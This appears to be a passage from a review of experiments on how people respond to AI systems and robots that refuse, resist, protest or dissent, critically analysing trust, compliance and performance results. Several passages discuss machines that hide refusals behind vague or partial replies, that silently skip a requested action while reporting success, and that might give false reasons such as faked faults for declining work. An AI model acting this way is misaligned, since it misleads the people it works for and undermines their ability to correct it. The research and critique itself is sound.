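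This advice has a problem, because the study defines partial compliance as a reply that "appears cooperative but is deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete" and contains no explicit refusal. For example, a chatbot asked how companies prevent intrusions might answer that they use several layers of protection and review them regularly. The first column suggests that many participants took this kind of answer for an attempt to help. Participants also rated it about as transparent as a refusal with a reason, although the chatbot was concealing its decision to withhold information. The transparency rating therefore measures how open the chatbot seemed, which can be high when the chatbot hides its refusal well.

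This experiment included false refusals, which most studies of refusing robots leave out. For half the participants, the chatbot refused the malicious requests and answered the harmless ones. For the other half, it did the reverse. Overall, refusing the malicious requests rather than the harmless ones made little difference to the chatbot's ratings.

Adding up all the terms in Zheng and colleagues' regression shows that, after a flat refusal, estimated satisfaction was about 0.7 points lower for harmless requests than for malicious ones. After partial compliance there was practically no difference, perhaps because people did not realise that the chatbot had refused them. Zheng and colleagues instead report that participants reacted worse to a refusal when their assigned motive was malicious, which they infer from individual terms in the regression.

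The experiment could not test whether partial compliance is safe, because the researchers had screened all the answers, including the fully compliant ones, to make sure they contained nothing harmful. Since even a fully compliant answer could not have helped an intruder much, giving a vague one instead could not have prevented an attack.

Zheng and colleagues also tested six reward models, the kind of model developers use to score answers during training. These often ranked partial compliance below the other refusals, which the researchers see as a conflict with what users want. The ranking may still be sensible, since developers have good reason to train chatbots not to be evasive.

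### One request, three refusals

The main ways to word and explain a refusal are easier to compare for a single request, such as a worker telling a warehouse robot to put a pallet in front of an emergency exit.

| Refusal | What the robot says | What the worker still needs to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Bare | "I can't do that." | Whether the robot is broken, unable or unwilling, and where the pallet could go |
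| With a reason | "I can't put the pallet there because it would block the emergency exit." | Where the pallet could go |
| With a reason and an alternative | "I can't put the pallet there because it would block the emergency exit. There is room beside the loading door. Shall I put it there?" | Whether the loading door suits the next job |

Giving a reason also lets the worker correct the robot. If builders closed that exit last month and opened another, the worker can tell the robot and override the mistaken refusal. After a bare refusal, the worker may not know what to check. Suggesting an alternative saves the worker a search, but the robot can only suggest a good one if it knows what the pallet is for. The robot should ask before acting on its suggestion, because using the loading door would create a new problem if a lorry is about to unload there.

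Longer replies also take time, and Hanson and colleagues note that people under pressure may want shorter ones. A guide robot whose handler is about to step in front of a car should stop first and explain afterwards.

Briggs and Wasylyshyn's *Beyond Justification* (2026), a short conference paper, covers the third kind of refusal, rejections with constructive elaborations. Its title says that these elaborations "may improve" evaluations of trustworthiness.

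Caution seems right, because offering an alternative has added little to ratings in other studies. In Kuzmenko and Shvai's vignettes, a refusal with an alternative earned barely more trust than one that only expressed concern. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, people were about as satisfied with a redirection as with a reason, but found the redirection less transparent. However, the chatbot redirected people to a related, safer topic, which may not help with the original task. Offering a space beside the loading door helps the worker store the pallet, which is the original aim.

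An alternative of that kind may improve results much more than ratings, as rerouting did for the simulated drones in *R-HTN*. A vignette study cannot measure this advantage because participants only read about storing a pallet and don't have to do it.

### When a better-received refusal is a worse one

A pleasant redirection can hide the fact that the AI has not done what the person asked. Suppose a user tells an AI office assistant to summarise some personnel files and email the summary to an outside address. The assistant writes the summary, decides not to send it, and replies, "Your summary is ready, and I've highlighted the main points." The user goes home without realising that the email was not sent. A flat "I won't send this" would have annoyed the user, who could then have corrected the address, asked someone for permission or phoned the recipient. In a questionnaire that afternoon,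 the user would still rate the friendlier reply higher.

The harm is greater in a team, where other people act on what they think has happened. If a nurse believes that a robot has delivered a sample, they may tell a doctor to expect the result. An experiment could detect such mistakes by asking participants, after the reply, whether the machine did what they asked and what they would do next. A wording that scored well on satisfaction but left a third of people mistaken about the outcome would be a poor choice for a hospital.

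An explanation can also make people accept a refusal they should have questioned. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports on an experiment in which 228 experienced evaluators reviewed innovation proposals with help from AI. The findings suggest that evaluators may make worse decisions when the AI explains its recommendations than when it simply gives them. The experiment tested recommendations rather than refusals, but a person deciding whether to override a refusal also has to judge whether the AI's reason is good.

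Giving reasons for refusals could raise or lower the gain for the invented team that makes 100 requests and loses ten minutes to each false refusal. The AI correctly declines 1.8 requests on average and wrongly declines 4.9, and the team gains 39 minutes if it accepts every refusal. Suppose reasons add half a minute to each refusal. If they help people recognise and override every false refusal, the team loses only a minute and a half to each one, and its gain rises to 80 minutes. If the reasons only reassure people, who still accept every refusal, the gain falls to 36 minutes.

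Both kinds of reason could receive the same satisfaction score. A soothing reason would even help a team that had been overriding nearly every refusal without checking it, because the team would accept more of the correct refusals. To tell whether a wording helps, researchers therefore need to know how people responded to refusals before, and whether the new wording changes which ones they override.

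## Task experiments with a partner that refuses or resists

In a task experiment, a refusal can leave participants in the middle of a job without the help they were counting on, whereas someone reading a vignette loses nothing. Several research groups have run such experiments by giving one person a task and a machine that declines, objects or resists. Few of these experiments measure trust, behaviour and performance together.

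### Trust after a refusal

In *When Robots Say No: Temporal Trust Recovery Through Explanation*, Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) had 38 people play a firefighting game with a robot teammate. The paper shares only its main title with Kuzmenko and Shvai's simulation. Players searched a burning building for about 20 minutes. They could put out some fires alone but needed the robot for others. Between jobs, the robot searched the building by itself.

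Halfway through, the player called the robot to a shared fire, but it did not come because it was helping someone else get out, which the player could not see. Half the players received the message "I'm busy." The other half were told that the robot could not come yet because it had to "go help someone evacuate the building first". Thirty seconds later the robot was available again, and the rest of the game was the same for everyone. Players rated their trust in the robot from 1 to 10 at nine points in the game.

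| Message | Just before the refusal | Just after | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Explanation | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

Trust fell by more than three points in both groups after the refusal. By the end, players who had read the explanation had regained nearly all the trust they had lost, and the others about half. The final difference between the groups was statistically significant (p = 0.026). Measuring trust only right after the refusal would have shown almost no benefit from explaining. The results did not support Aha and Coman's suggestion that trust might end up higher after a refusal than before it, even with an explanation.

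Webb and colleagues suggest that people react emotionally to the rejection and weigh the reason afterwards. Players may instead have given the reason little weight until the robot's later behavior supported it. A player who has just read the explanation cannot check it and still has to deal with a fire without help. Once the robot returns and works normally, the explanation becomes more credible, whereas a player told only "I'm busy" still doesn't know what could have been more important than a fire. Researchers could test this by having the robot give the same explanation and then stay away.

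The two messages also differed in more than the reason given. "I'm busy" is curt and leaves the player unsure whether the robot will come back, while the word "first" in the longer message implies that it will. Players may have valued that implied promise, or the politer wording, as much as learning about the evacuation.

Questionnaire results were less encouraging. Players completed the Trust Perception Scale, which Briggs and Wasylyshyn also used, before and after the game. Scores fell by 6.4 percentage points in the "I'm busy" group and by 5.8 in the explanation group. Webb and colleagues count this as further evidence for explaining, because only the fall in the "I'm busy" group was statistically significant. But the two falls are almost the same size, so the overall scores are no real evidence that the explanation helped. Individual items were more favourable: ratings of the robot's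 integrity and of whether it acted as part of the team rose in the explanation group and fell in the other.

This game could not test whether the refusal made players rely on the robot less, because they had to use it for the shared fires. Webb and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. The paper also reports no measure of how quickly or how well the players put out the fires.

The robot also refused only once. Webb and colleagues cite an experiment by Esterwood and Robert (2023) in which a robot repeatedly broke people's trust, and apologies, denials, promises and explanations all failed to restore it fully. A robot that refuses its partner several times in a shift might therefore not regain trust as well as this one did, even if it has a good reason each time.

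### Errors and choices

In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025) examined how people's trust in a partner changes once they learn whether it failed to help because it could not or because it would not. They sent 44 students on two virtual reconnaissance missions with a partner that led the way and warned them about explosives. The partner was a human soldier for half the students and a four-legged robot for the other half.

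In each mission, the student followed the partner's directions and an explosion went off a few metres ahead, doing no harm. The partner then admitted that it had exposed the student to danger. In one mission it blamed its sensor, which had been "too weak to detect the explosive". In the other it said it had deliberately recommended the quickest route because they were losing time.

Students rated the partner from 1 to 5 on ability, benevolence (whether it acted in their interest) and integrity (whether it was honest and principled).

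| Explanation | Quality | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

Blaming the sensor restored the partner's benevolence and integrity ratings almost completely and its ability rating in part. Admitting a choice restored some of the ability rating, left the integrity rating about the same and lowered the benevolence rating further. The pattern was the same for the soldier and the robot. Students also liked the partner less when it admitted a choice, though they were not significantly less willing to take it on another mission. The experiment did not measure the students' performance on the missions.

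The scouting partner had not turned down any request, so this is only indirect evidence about refusals. A deliberate refusal is also a choice, though, and the firefighting robot's integrity rating rose after the explanation even though its choice had left its partner without help. The most likely reason for the difference is that the firefighting robot went to help someone in danger, while the scouting partner put the student in danger to save time. Players in the firefighting game also had half a game of normal cooperation to get over the refusal, whereas the students gave their last ratings soon after the explanation.

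Of the two explanations, only the one about the sensor admitted fault. It began with "I failed to advise you correctly", which Kox, Hennekens and colleagues think may have turned it into an apology. Some students also saw the sensor as separate from the robot, so they could blame the sensor and still think well of the robot.

These results give designers a further incentive to have robots state false reasons. A robot that declines a job because another job matters more might keep more goodwill by saying that something had broken. A worker who believed this would send the robot for repair and expect it to comply next time.

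Webb and colleagues describe a navigation experiment by Bai and Chen (2024) in which a robot deviated from a person's directions. Explanations that pointed to external causes repaired trust best, and those that attributed the deviation to the robot's integrity did worst. The true reason for a refusal is often external, as when a guide robot stops for a car, so a robot can often give the more effective explanation truthfully.

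Lyons, Hamdan and Vo (2023), in *Explanations and trust*, found something similar with a search-and-rescue robot. They showed 148 people online videos in which the robot first followed its planned search path, later left it, and then talked with its human partner about what had happened. After the robot left the path, viewers trusted it less and held it more responsible and the human less. Trust fell least when the explanation gave the robot's reason for leaving the path and showed that it was aware of its surroundings. The result has the same weakness as the vignette studies, because participants only watched the search.

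Departing from a plan can also help the team, but most of these experiments do not allow for this. In *The Journey or the Destination*, Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024) gave 82 people a virtual mission with a robot that left the agreed plan, either with or without an explanation. The departure led to a better outcome for some participants and a worse one for others. According to Webb and colleagues, more transparent explanations made trust higher and steadier. Varying the outcome as well as the explanation lets researchers separate people's reaction to a surprise from their reaction to a mistake.

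### Whether people give in

In *Investigating the effects of robotic displays of protest and distress*, Briggs and Scheutz (2012) had 20 students give orders to a small Nao robot. When the robot protested about a tower of cans, people could accept or override its refusal, regardless of whether they resented or admired it.

Before the task, each student watched the robot put the last can on a red tower and heard that it was "very proud" of its work. The student then ordered the robot to knock down towers of three colours. Knocking down one tower was enough to complete the task, but the researchers had told students that more fallen cans were better. The robot obeyed every order from ten students, but with the other ten it objected to the first two orders to knock down the red tower ("But I worked really hard on it!"). At the third order it knelt and made sobbing noises, and at the fourth it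 obeyed.

Four of the ten students whose robot protested left the red tower standing. Eight of the ten turned to another tower after a protest, at least for a while, and the other two had no other tower left. One student tried to bargain by telling the robot to knock the tower down and then rebuild it. The paper reports p = .4334 for the main result, evidently a slip for .0433, the value a one-sided test gives if nobody in the obedient robot's group left the tower standing. A two-sided test would give .087, so the evidence from this experiment alone is weak.

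On nine-point scales, students whose robot protested were less comfortable ordering it to knock down the red tower (5.0 versus 8.5) and found it less cooperative (6.1 versus 8.7). But they rated its comprehension much higher (7.9 versus 4.1), apparently because the objection convinced them that it understood what was going on.

Two more experiments used the same task, one in the same paper and one in *Actions Speak Louder Than Looks* by Briggs, Gessell and colleagues (2014). In the 2014 experiment, the robot taking the orders protested on behalf of another robot that had built the tower. Every participant in the table worked with a robot that would protest, although one student in the 2012 follow-up never gave it a reason to.

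| Experiment | Protesting robot | People | Had the red tower knocked down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, main experiment | Small humanoid that built the tower | 10 | 6 |
| 2012, follow-up | Small humanoid that built the tower | 13 | 5 |
| 2014 | Small humanoid defending another robot's work | 13 | 9 |
| 2014 | Wheeled robot defending another robot's work | 14 | 11 |

A humanoid body made no significant difference. People spared the tower more often when the robot was defending its own work (12 of 23) than when it was defending another robot's (7 of 27), but with so few people and two years between the experiments, the difference could easily be chance.

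People's beliefs about the robot may have mattered more. In the 2012 follow-up, students who forced the robot to knock down the tower were more inclined to think that someone was controlling it remotely, as an experimenter outside the room in fact was. Briggs, Gessell and colleagues found no such link in 2014, but people who spared the tower were much less sure that the robot was "supposed to" knock it down, with an average of 3.9 out of 9 against 7.7 for those who went ahead. When asked to what extent the robot was supposed to obey, about half the participants took the question to be about what its makers had designed or programmed it to do. The researchers asked after the task, so some participants may have adjusted their view of what the robot was supposed to do to fit what they had already done.

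These experiments are unusually useful for studying reliance because they directly record whether people override the robot. Briggs and Scheutz wanted to know whether a robot could discourage people from overriding its ethical objections too casually, and it appears that it sometimes can. However, the robot's protest gave the students no information that should have changed their minds. Under the researchers' instructions, knocking down the tower was the better result, so students who gave in did worse at the task. Sobbing would work just as well for a robot whose objection was wrong, so a robot that protested often might get its way while the team got less done.

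Calmer opposition can also change what people do. Groom, Nass and Leila Takayama published an experiment on disagreement in 2009, *I'm Sorry, Dave*. Forty people ranked items by their usefulness for surviving in a desert and discussed the ranking with a robot. The robot either agreed with every choice or disagreed with some, and its voice came either from its body or from a separate control box.

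People changed their answers more often when the robot disagreed with them, but they felt less similar to it. They liked a disagreeing robot better when its voice came from the box, and an agreeing robot better when its voice came from its body. Separating the voice from the body apparently made disagreement easier to accept. The changed answers measure how much people relied on the robot, and a robot that disagreed at random could also change people's answers. The changes would count as better performance only if they brought people's rankings closer to an expert's.

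In *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*, Haring, Satterfield and colleagues (2021) made the machine more insistent and gave it some authority. Participants practised finding hostile vehicles in blurry radar images, and a coach called Alex gave feedback after each image. They could ask to move on to a test whenever they felt ready. The first four times they asked, the coach urged them to keep practising, at first politely and finally by claiming that more practice was "absolutely essential". The fifth request ended the session, and there was no test. The researchers adapted the coach's wording from Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an experimenter pressed people to keep giving what they believed were electric shocks.

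The first study had 60 civilian participants, and the second had 91 US Air Force cadets. The coach was a person, a Nao robot, a modified Roomba vacuum cleaner or, for some cadets, a Baxter robot about six feet tall. The table shows how much people practised between their first and fifth requests to stop.

| Coach | Civilians: minutes | Civilians: images | Cadets: minutes | Cadets: images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
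| Person | 21.5 | 86 | 27.6 | 121 |
| Nao | 9.6 | 28 | 8.8 | 29 |
| Modified Roomba | 9.8 | 32 | 11.4 | 42 |
| Baxter | not used | not used | 7.8 | 33 |

People practised for about nine minutes before they first asked to stop, and the robot coaches roughly doubled their total practice time. A human coach kept them going two to three times as long as the robots did. The robots' size and shape made no significant difference, and the cadets, who live under a strict chain of command, obeyed the robots for about as long as the civilians did.

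Some of this practice time may have had little to do with the coach. Every group had a coach, and the program did not end the practice until the fifth request to stop, whatever the coach said. A person who carried on because the button did not seem to work would count as compliant. Comparison with a group that saw only a written notice would show how much the coach added.

Accuracy during the extra practice did not differ significantly between coaches, although participants with the human coach examined about three times as many images. Haring and colleagues conclude that people kept working carefully even for a robot. The paper does not compare people's accuracy at the beginning and end of the extra practice, so it gives no direct evidence that continuing was worthwhile. The researchers did not measure trust, but several participants complained afterwards that the coach's feedback had not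 helped them.

The coach's objection was also weak, because every 25 images the program displayed an invented score slightly above the pass mark, which gave participants good reason to think they were ready. In effect, the coach resisted a reasonable request four times, and each participant lost about ten minutes. Machines that keep objecting politely could waste a lot of time without anyone recording a dispute.

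### Whether the work suffers

Stolzenwald and Mayol-Cuevas (2019), in *Rebellion and Obedience*, measured users' frustration and how fast they worked. Their robot is a handheld tool with a tip that moves by itself. The user carries the tool towards a target while an eye tracker follows their gaze. The software uses the last four seconds of gaze data to predict which target the user has in mind. In tests with the tip held still, its predictions of where people would put a block were 93% accurate at the moment they did so and 80% accurate a second and a half earlier.

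Participants used the robot to copy a pattern of blocks on a television screen, picking up each block and placing it where it belonged. They did this three times, with the robot in a different mode each time and the modes in random order. In one mode, the robot moved towards the target it predicted they wanted. In "rebel" mode, it moved towards the target it predicted they wanted least, and in another it picked a valid target at random. The researchers told participants only that the robot would move and try to help.

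The analysis covered 18 of the 20 participants. They were significantly more frustrated with the rebelling robot than with the one that followed their intentions (p = .019), and frustration with the random robot fell in between. People also had to correct their movements more often when the robot rebelled. But the robot's behaviour had no detectable effect on the number of blocks completed per minute, or on a combined score for how demanding the task felt.

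Participants' comments help explain how frustration could rise without slowing the work. One person wrote, "Now the robot does its own thing, I don't like it." Another found rebel mode easier "because I did not have to think much". Some people fought the robot for control and others let it lead, so the average may hide opposite effects. In a fast shooting task that Stolzenwald and Mayol-Cuevas studied earlier, people did better with a robot that made every decision than without its help. At high speeds, the advantage was clearest with a robot that took account of where they were looking, and they rated that robot more helpful.

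Resistance may still harm performance. With 18 people, the experiment was likely to detect only a fairly large difference in speed, and the paper does not report the average speeds, so readers cannot judge how large a difference it might have missed. The task also limited the harm resistance could do, because people could place the blocks in almost any order, and a user who followed the robot to an unwanted block still made progress. In a task where order matters, such as assembling a pump, going to the wrong part could mean taking the work apart again.

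For the same reason, the experiment could not have found a benefit from rebelling. The robot had no information about the task that the user lacked, and the researchers made it oppose the user only to test its predictions. If users became more frustrated when the robot avoided the predicted target, the predictions were probably right. Stolzenwald and Mayol-Cuevas therefore advise robots to follow the user's intention when the available subtasks are about equally important. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't cover what a robot should do when one of the subtasks is a mistake.

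### What the designs share

The table compares the experiments in which people worked directly with a machine that refused, resisted or put them at risk, except the two described only briefly above. The last column shows what would have been lost by obeying.

| Experiment | People | Time with the machine | Harm from obeying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webb and colleagues | 38 | About 20 minutes | Delay for someone leaving a burning building |
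| Kox, Hennekens and colleagues | 44 | Two missions of about 12 minutes | No request to obey |
| Briggs and Scheutz; Briggs, Gessell and colleagues | 20, 13 and 27 | One session | The loss of a tower of cans |
| Haring and colleagues | 60 and 91 | Up to an hour | None |
| Stolzenwald and Mayol-Cuevas | 18 | Three trials of a few minutes | None |

Most of these samples are small. With 19 people in each group, as in the firefighting game, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. Failing to find an effect on trust, speed or accuracy is therefore weak evidence that there was none. Small experiments that do find an effect also tend to overestimate it.

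The sessions were too short for people to learn when their partner would refuse. Nobody had warned the firefighters that the robot might not come, and the protest experiments gave students a list of commands the robot understood. Surprise may explain much of the fall in trust. After a month, a worker might find the same refusals easy to predict, or might have grown tired of them and begun overriding every one.

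The researchers also scripted the resistance in advance or controlled the machine from another room. This lets them give everyone the same refusal at the same moment, but it removes the mistakes a real machine would make in judging when to refuse. People working with a real machine would have to judge how often its refusals were right, which participants can't do from a single scripted refusal.

The most serious gap is that few of these experiments include a case in which obedience would have hurt the team. Webb and colleagues wrote such a case into their story, but every player's robot refused, and the game did not score whether the person got out of the building. A robot that came at once would probably have kept the player's trust, because the player would not have known that anyone else needed help. In the block-copying and radar tasks, there was no good reason for the machine to resist,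 so these experiments could measure only the harm resistance does, not any benefit.

The firefighting game could fill this gap with four versions. In two, someone would need help to get out, and in the other two, nobody would. In each pair, the robot would refuse the player's call in one version and obey it in the other. The score would cover people who got out as well as fires, and some players would learn at the end what the robot had been doing. Comparing the versions would show how much a correct refusal raises the score, how much a mistaken one lowers it, and whether players' trust changes with either effect. Players would also need a way to insist that the robot come at once, so that researchers could measure how often people override a refusal that protects someone they cannot see.

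## Group experiments with AI members that disagree or vote

When an AI teammate objects in front of a group, everyone hears it. For example, a charge nurse might tell a ward robot to help a patient out of bed, and the robot might answer that the patient's blood pressure is too low. A junior nurse with the same worry may then feel able to speak up, or may keep quiet because the robot has already raised it.

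Several researchers have added AI members to small groups of people. These AIs argue with the group or vote against it, but none declines a request, so the experiments provide only indirect evidence about refusal. Some of the experiments do score the answers people reach, which few experiments on machines that refuse requests have done.

### Genuine and assigned dissent

Groups often decide badly because their members mostly discuss what everyone already knows. Suppose three people are choosing a new colleague, and each has phoned a different reference. If all three initially prefer the same candidate, they may settle on that person before anyone mentions the phone calls. If one member prefers someone else, the others have to give their reasons, and the group is then more likely to discuss what the references said.

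Dissent also makes it easier for other people to disagree. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth argues that a majority's power lies in its unanimity, so a single challenger frees others to speak, even if the challenger is wrong.

Organisations sometimes try to get these benefits by appointing a devil's advocate, who argues against the group regardless of their own view. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment that compared a devil's advocate with a genuine dissenter. Each participant favoured a low sum in a compensation case and learned that two other people agreed. In some versions, a person called B argued for a high sum, either as a real opinion or as devil's advocate at the experimenter's request. The researchers scripted B's arguments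 and used the same ones in both cases.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, report that in an earlier study, apparently this one, the devil's advocate mainly led people to find more support for the view they already held. Their own experiment compared a genuine dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one known to believe the assigned position, one known to reject it, and one whose opinion nobody knew. The genuine dissenter led people to more and better solutions than any of the three. Even the advocate who believed the assigned position did worse, so an argument seems to be less effective when people know it was assigned.

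Assigned dissent can still be useful. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, gave 25 groups a complicated planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate worked from better assumptions than groups that debated two opposing plans, but took longer to finish.

An AI instructed to disagree is a devil's advocate if people know about the instructions, but otherwise they may take it for a colleague who really disagrees.

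### Contrarian members in disguise

Yan, Han and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, tested AI members that people did not know about. Their 905 participants each did a task alone, discussed it for ten minutes in a three-member text chat, and then did it alone again. The task was to rank salvaged items by importance for survival after a crash in a freezing wilderness, decide how a self-driving car should choose between its passenger and several pedestrians, or invent a film plot. Only the survival ranking had an expert answer to compare with.

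Each group had three members, of whom none, one or two were AIs. Everyone, including the AIs, used a made-up name. Supportive AIs encouraged people and looked for agreement, while contrarian AIs questioned assumptions and challenged any consensus that was forming. Each AI checked the chat about every 25 seconds and had a 50% chance of posting, which works out to about 12 messages per discussion.

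The researchers revealed the AIs only at the end, after asking participants which teammates were human. Participants labelled 31% of the AIs and 28% of the humans as AI, so they could hardly tell the two apart.

Psychological safety is people's sense that they can speak up, admit mistakes and take risks in their team without being punished. Yan and colleagues measured it with a standard seven-item questionnaire, which includes the statement "It is safe to take a risk on this team." Two raters who did not know which groups contained AIs scored the quality of each discussion from its transcript. The table shows differences from all-human groups, in standard deviations.

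| Measure | Two people, one supportive AI | Two people, one contrarian AI | One person, two contrarian AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | +0.15 (not significant) | −0.67 | −0.88 |
| Discussion quality | +0.59 | −0.86 | Not significant |
| Individual improvement, survival task | Not significant | +0.85 | Not significant |

Contrarians made people feel less safe and made discussions look worse, yet people who had argued with one contrarian improved their survival rankings more than people in all-human groups did. This advantage was 0.88 in the paper's main model and 0.85 in a direct comparison within the task. Contrarians made no significant difference to individual performance in the other two tasks. Satisfaction with the team was somewhat lower with contrarians, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

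Yan and colleagues present the effects on safety and discussion quality as general, but the main figures may come from a single task, probably the film plot. Their 572 groups were spread over 18 combinations of task and team, or about 32 groups for each. The statistics for these effects have between 51 and 67 degrees of freedom, about what comparing two of those combinations would give. A separate analysis that pooled all three tasks supports the general pattern, although it compares contrarian AIs with supportive ones. In that analysis, the direct and indirect effects add up to scores about 0.65 lower on safety and 1.1 lower on discussion quality for groups with only contrarian AIs.

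The two measures also partly reflect the behavior the researchers programmed. One questionnaire item is about whether anyone on the team would deliberately undermine the person's efforts, and people have some reason to say yes when a member opposes every emerging consensus. The raters scored the group's transcript, so the contrarian's own messages may have lowered the score.

The cause of the improvement in survival rankings is unclear. Opposition cannot be the whole explanation, because people who worked with two supportive AIs also improved more than those in all-human groups, by 0.62 standard deviations. A language model may know a good deal about the right answer because the survival exercise is a classic, but then one supportive AI or two contrarians should also have helped, and neither did so significantly.

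Yan and colleagues' experiment found better decisions in only one task, and people made those decisions alone afterwards. The researchers did not score a group answer. In a team that keeps working together, members who feel unsafe might also stop sharing what they know, which a ten-minute session cannot measure.

### Outvoted by two AI teammates

In an experiment by Hu and colleagues (2025), a person and two AI teammates designed a truss, the framework of bars that supports a bridge, and chose each change to it by majority vote. Because the AIs could vote, the person could not ignore them the way people can ignore an AI that only argues. *When AI Overrules You*, an article about the experiment, reports that 175 engineering students each completed 30 trials with AIs called Alex and Taylor.

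In some scenarios both AIs agreed with the student, and in others they outvoted the student. The researchers also varied whether the AIs were good at the task or often wrong.

Students who lost a vote did not react with strong negative emotions if the team's choice turned out well. This is encouraging for machines that overrule people for good reasons, but only if people find out how the choice turned out, which they often cannot after a refusal.

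The students' confidence in themselves was less well founded, because it did not depend on whether the team's choice was better or worse than their own. A student could be right, lose the vote and become less confident. Carnegie Mellon University's *Human & AI Hybrid Teams*, a summary of related research, describes people who blame themselves for an AI's poor performance and then continue to follow its bad advice. If false refusals had the same effect, people would become less willing to override an AI when they should.

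Team performance depended heavily on how good the AIs were, and even one poor AI could make it significantly worse. For example, suppose, with invented numbers, that a person picks the better of two changes 70% of the time and that two good AIs each do so 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 86% of the time. If an AI that is right only 30% of the time replaces one of the good ones, the majority is right 67% of the time, slightly less often than the person alone. This happens because the poor AI often cancels the good AI's vote or sides with the person when the person is wrong.

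If both AIs run on the same model, their mistakes are unlikely to be independent. In the extreme case, they always vote alike, so the person's vote never changes the result. The team is then right exactly as often as the model is, although it appears to decide by vote.

### AI devil's advocates and the accuracy of decisions

In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) openly assigned an AI to disagree. Groups of three, some of which later shrank to two, predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each person made a prediction alone, then saw one from a program called RiskComp, and then the group discussed the case. The researchers had left Black defendants with few earlier offences out of RiskComp's training data, and it did badly on them. It was wrong on about 44% of all the cases the groups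 could receive.

In some groups, a chatbot argued during the discussion against either RiskComp's prediction or the view that most members had started with. It either raised three points at the start and said nothing more, or replied to people throughout. The other groups had no such chatbot. In all, 350 people in 120 groups took part.

Of the four advocates, only the one that argued against RiskComp throughout made groups significantly more accurate. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations (p = .047), which is at most about seven percentage points. With four comparisons against the same control groups, a p-value this close to .05 could easily occur by chance. Advocates that argued against the group's majority had no significant effect.

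The groups with the most accurate decisions rated their own performance lowest in the experiment, at an average of 4.11 out of 5. They also rated their teammates' information as less useful than groups without an advocate did (3.82 compared with 4.41). Chiang and colleagues suggest that the constant argument made people uncomfortable. A company that chose among these designs by users' ratings of their team's performance would have rejected the only one with evidence of better decisions.

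The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, which is several generations old, and it sometimes repeated itself until people stopped listening. One participant wrote, "Let the devil dance by its own". A better model might be more persuasive to the majority.

*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gain. In the experiment, 138 groups of three tried to choose the best of three candidates for a faculty job. Each candidate had ten ratings. All three group members saw four of them, and each member also saw two that the others did not. The best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings, but each member's own information pointed to a different candidate. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, because the group can find the right answer only by pooling its members' private information.

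In two-thirds of the groups, a GPT-5 facilitator followed the chat. It could summarise the discussion, encourage a quiet member or play devil's advocate. After each message, it scored each option from 0 to 100 for how helpful it would be, and acted only if the best score was above 70. Playing devil's advocate scored highly when people agreed quickly without looking at alternatives. The facilitator could not see the ratings, so it had less information about the candidates than anyone in the group.

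In an experiment by Córdova and colleagues, 57% of the groups with an AI facilitator unanimously chose the right candidate, compared with 33% of those without one. Whether the AI wrote to the whole group or to each member privately made no difference to accuracy. The researchers did not test the devil's advocate role separately from the summaries and encouragement, so the experiment does not show how much that role contributed to the clear improvement in decisions. They cite earlier work by Alsobay and colleagues in which an AI facilitator got groups to share more information without reliably making them more accurate.

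The scoring may also exaggerate how much better the groups understood the candidates. A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate, and groups with a facilitator were much more likely to vote unanimously. Some of the gain may have come from persuading the third member in groups where two already had the right answer. Participants rated the discussion and their workload about the same with and without the AI, so those ratings alone would not have shown the improvement.

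### Juniors who disagree with seniors

Group members had equal standing in the experiments so far. A junior employee who disagrees with three managers has more to lose, and Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried to recreate this situation in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*. In each of 12 groups, three people played seniors and one played a junior. The researchers told them that the seniors would decide whether the junior received a bonus. The groups decided whom to promote and which contractor to hire. The instructions steered the seniors towards the safe option and the junior towards a bold one.

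Each group made one decision without AI and one with an AI that posted a polite counterargument about every eight messages. With the AI, juniors and seniors were both more satisfied with the process and the outcome. Psychological safety did not change significantly. The decisions had no right answer, so the results don't show whether the AI improved them.

*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) added a version designed to protect the junior. The junior could privately message the AI, which rephrased the message and posted it as its own opinion among its usual counterarguments. The seniors did not know about this channel. The table gives juniors' average ratings on a scale of 1 to 7.

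| Juniors' rating | No AI | AI counterarguments | AI also relays the junior's messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Overall experience of the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

Having the AI relay juniors' arguments as its own was meant to protect them, but in the statistical model their psychological safety was 1.40 points lower with the relay than without any AI. Interviews suggest two reasons. First, juniors watched the group dismiss their arguments and could not defend them without revealing whose they were. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Second, juniors had to wait for the AI's next turn before their point appeared.

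Final decisions followed the seniors' preferences about 80% of the time. One participant saw little point in the AI if the result would be the same. The paper reports how satisfying and feasible people found the outcome, but again has no independent measure of whether the decision was good.

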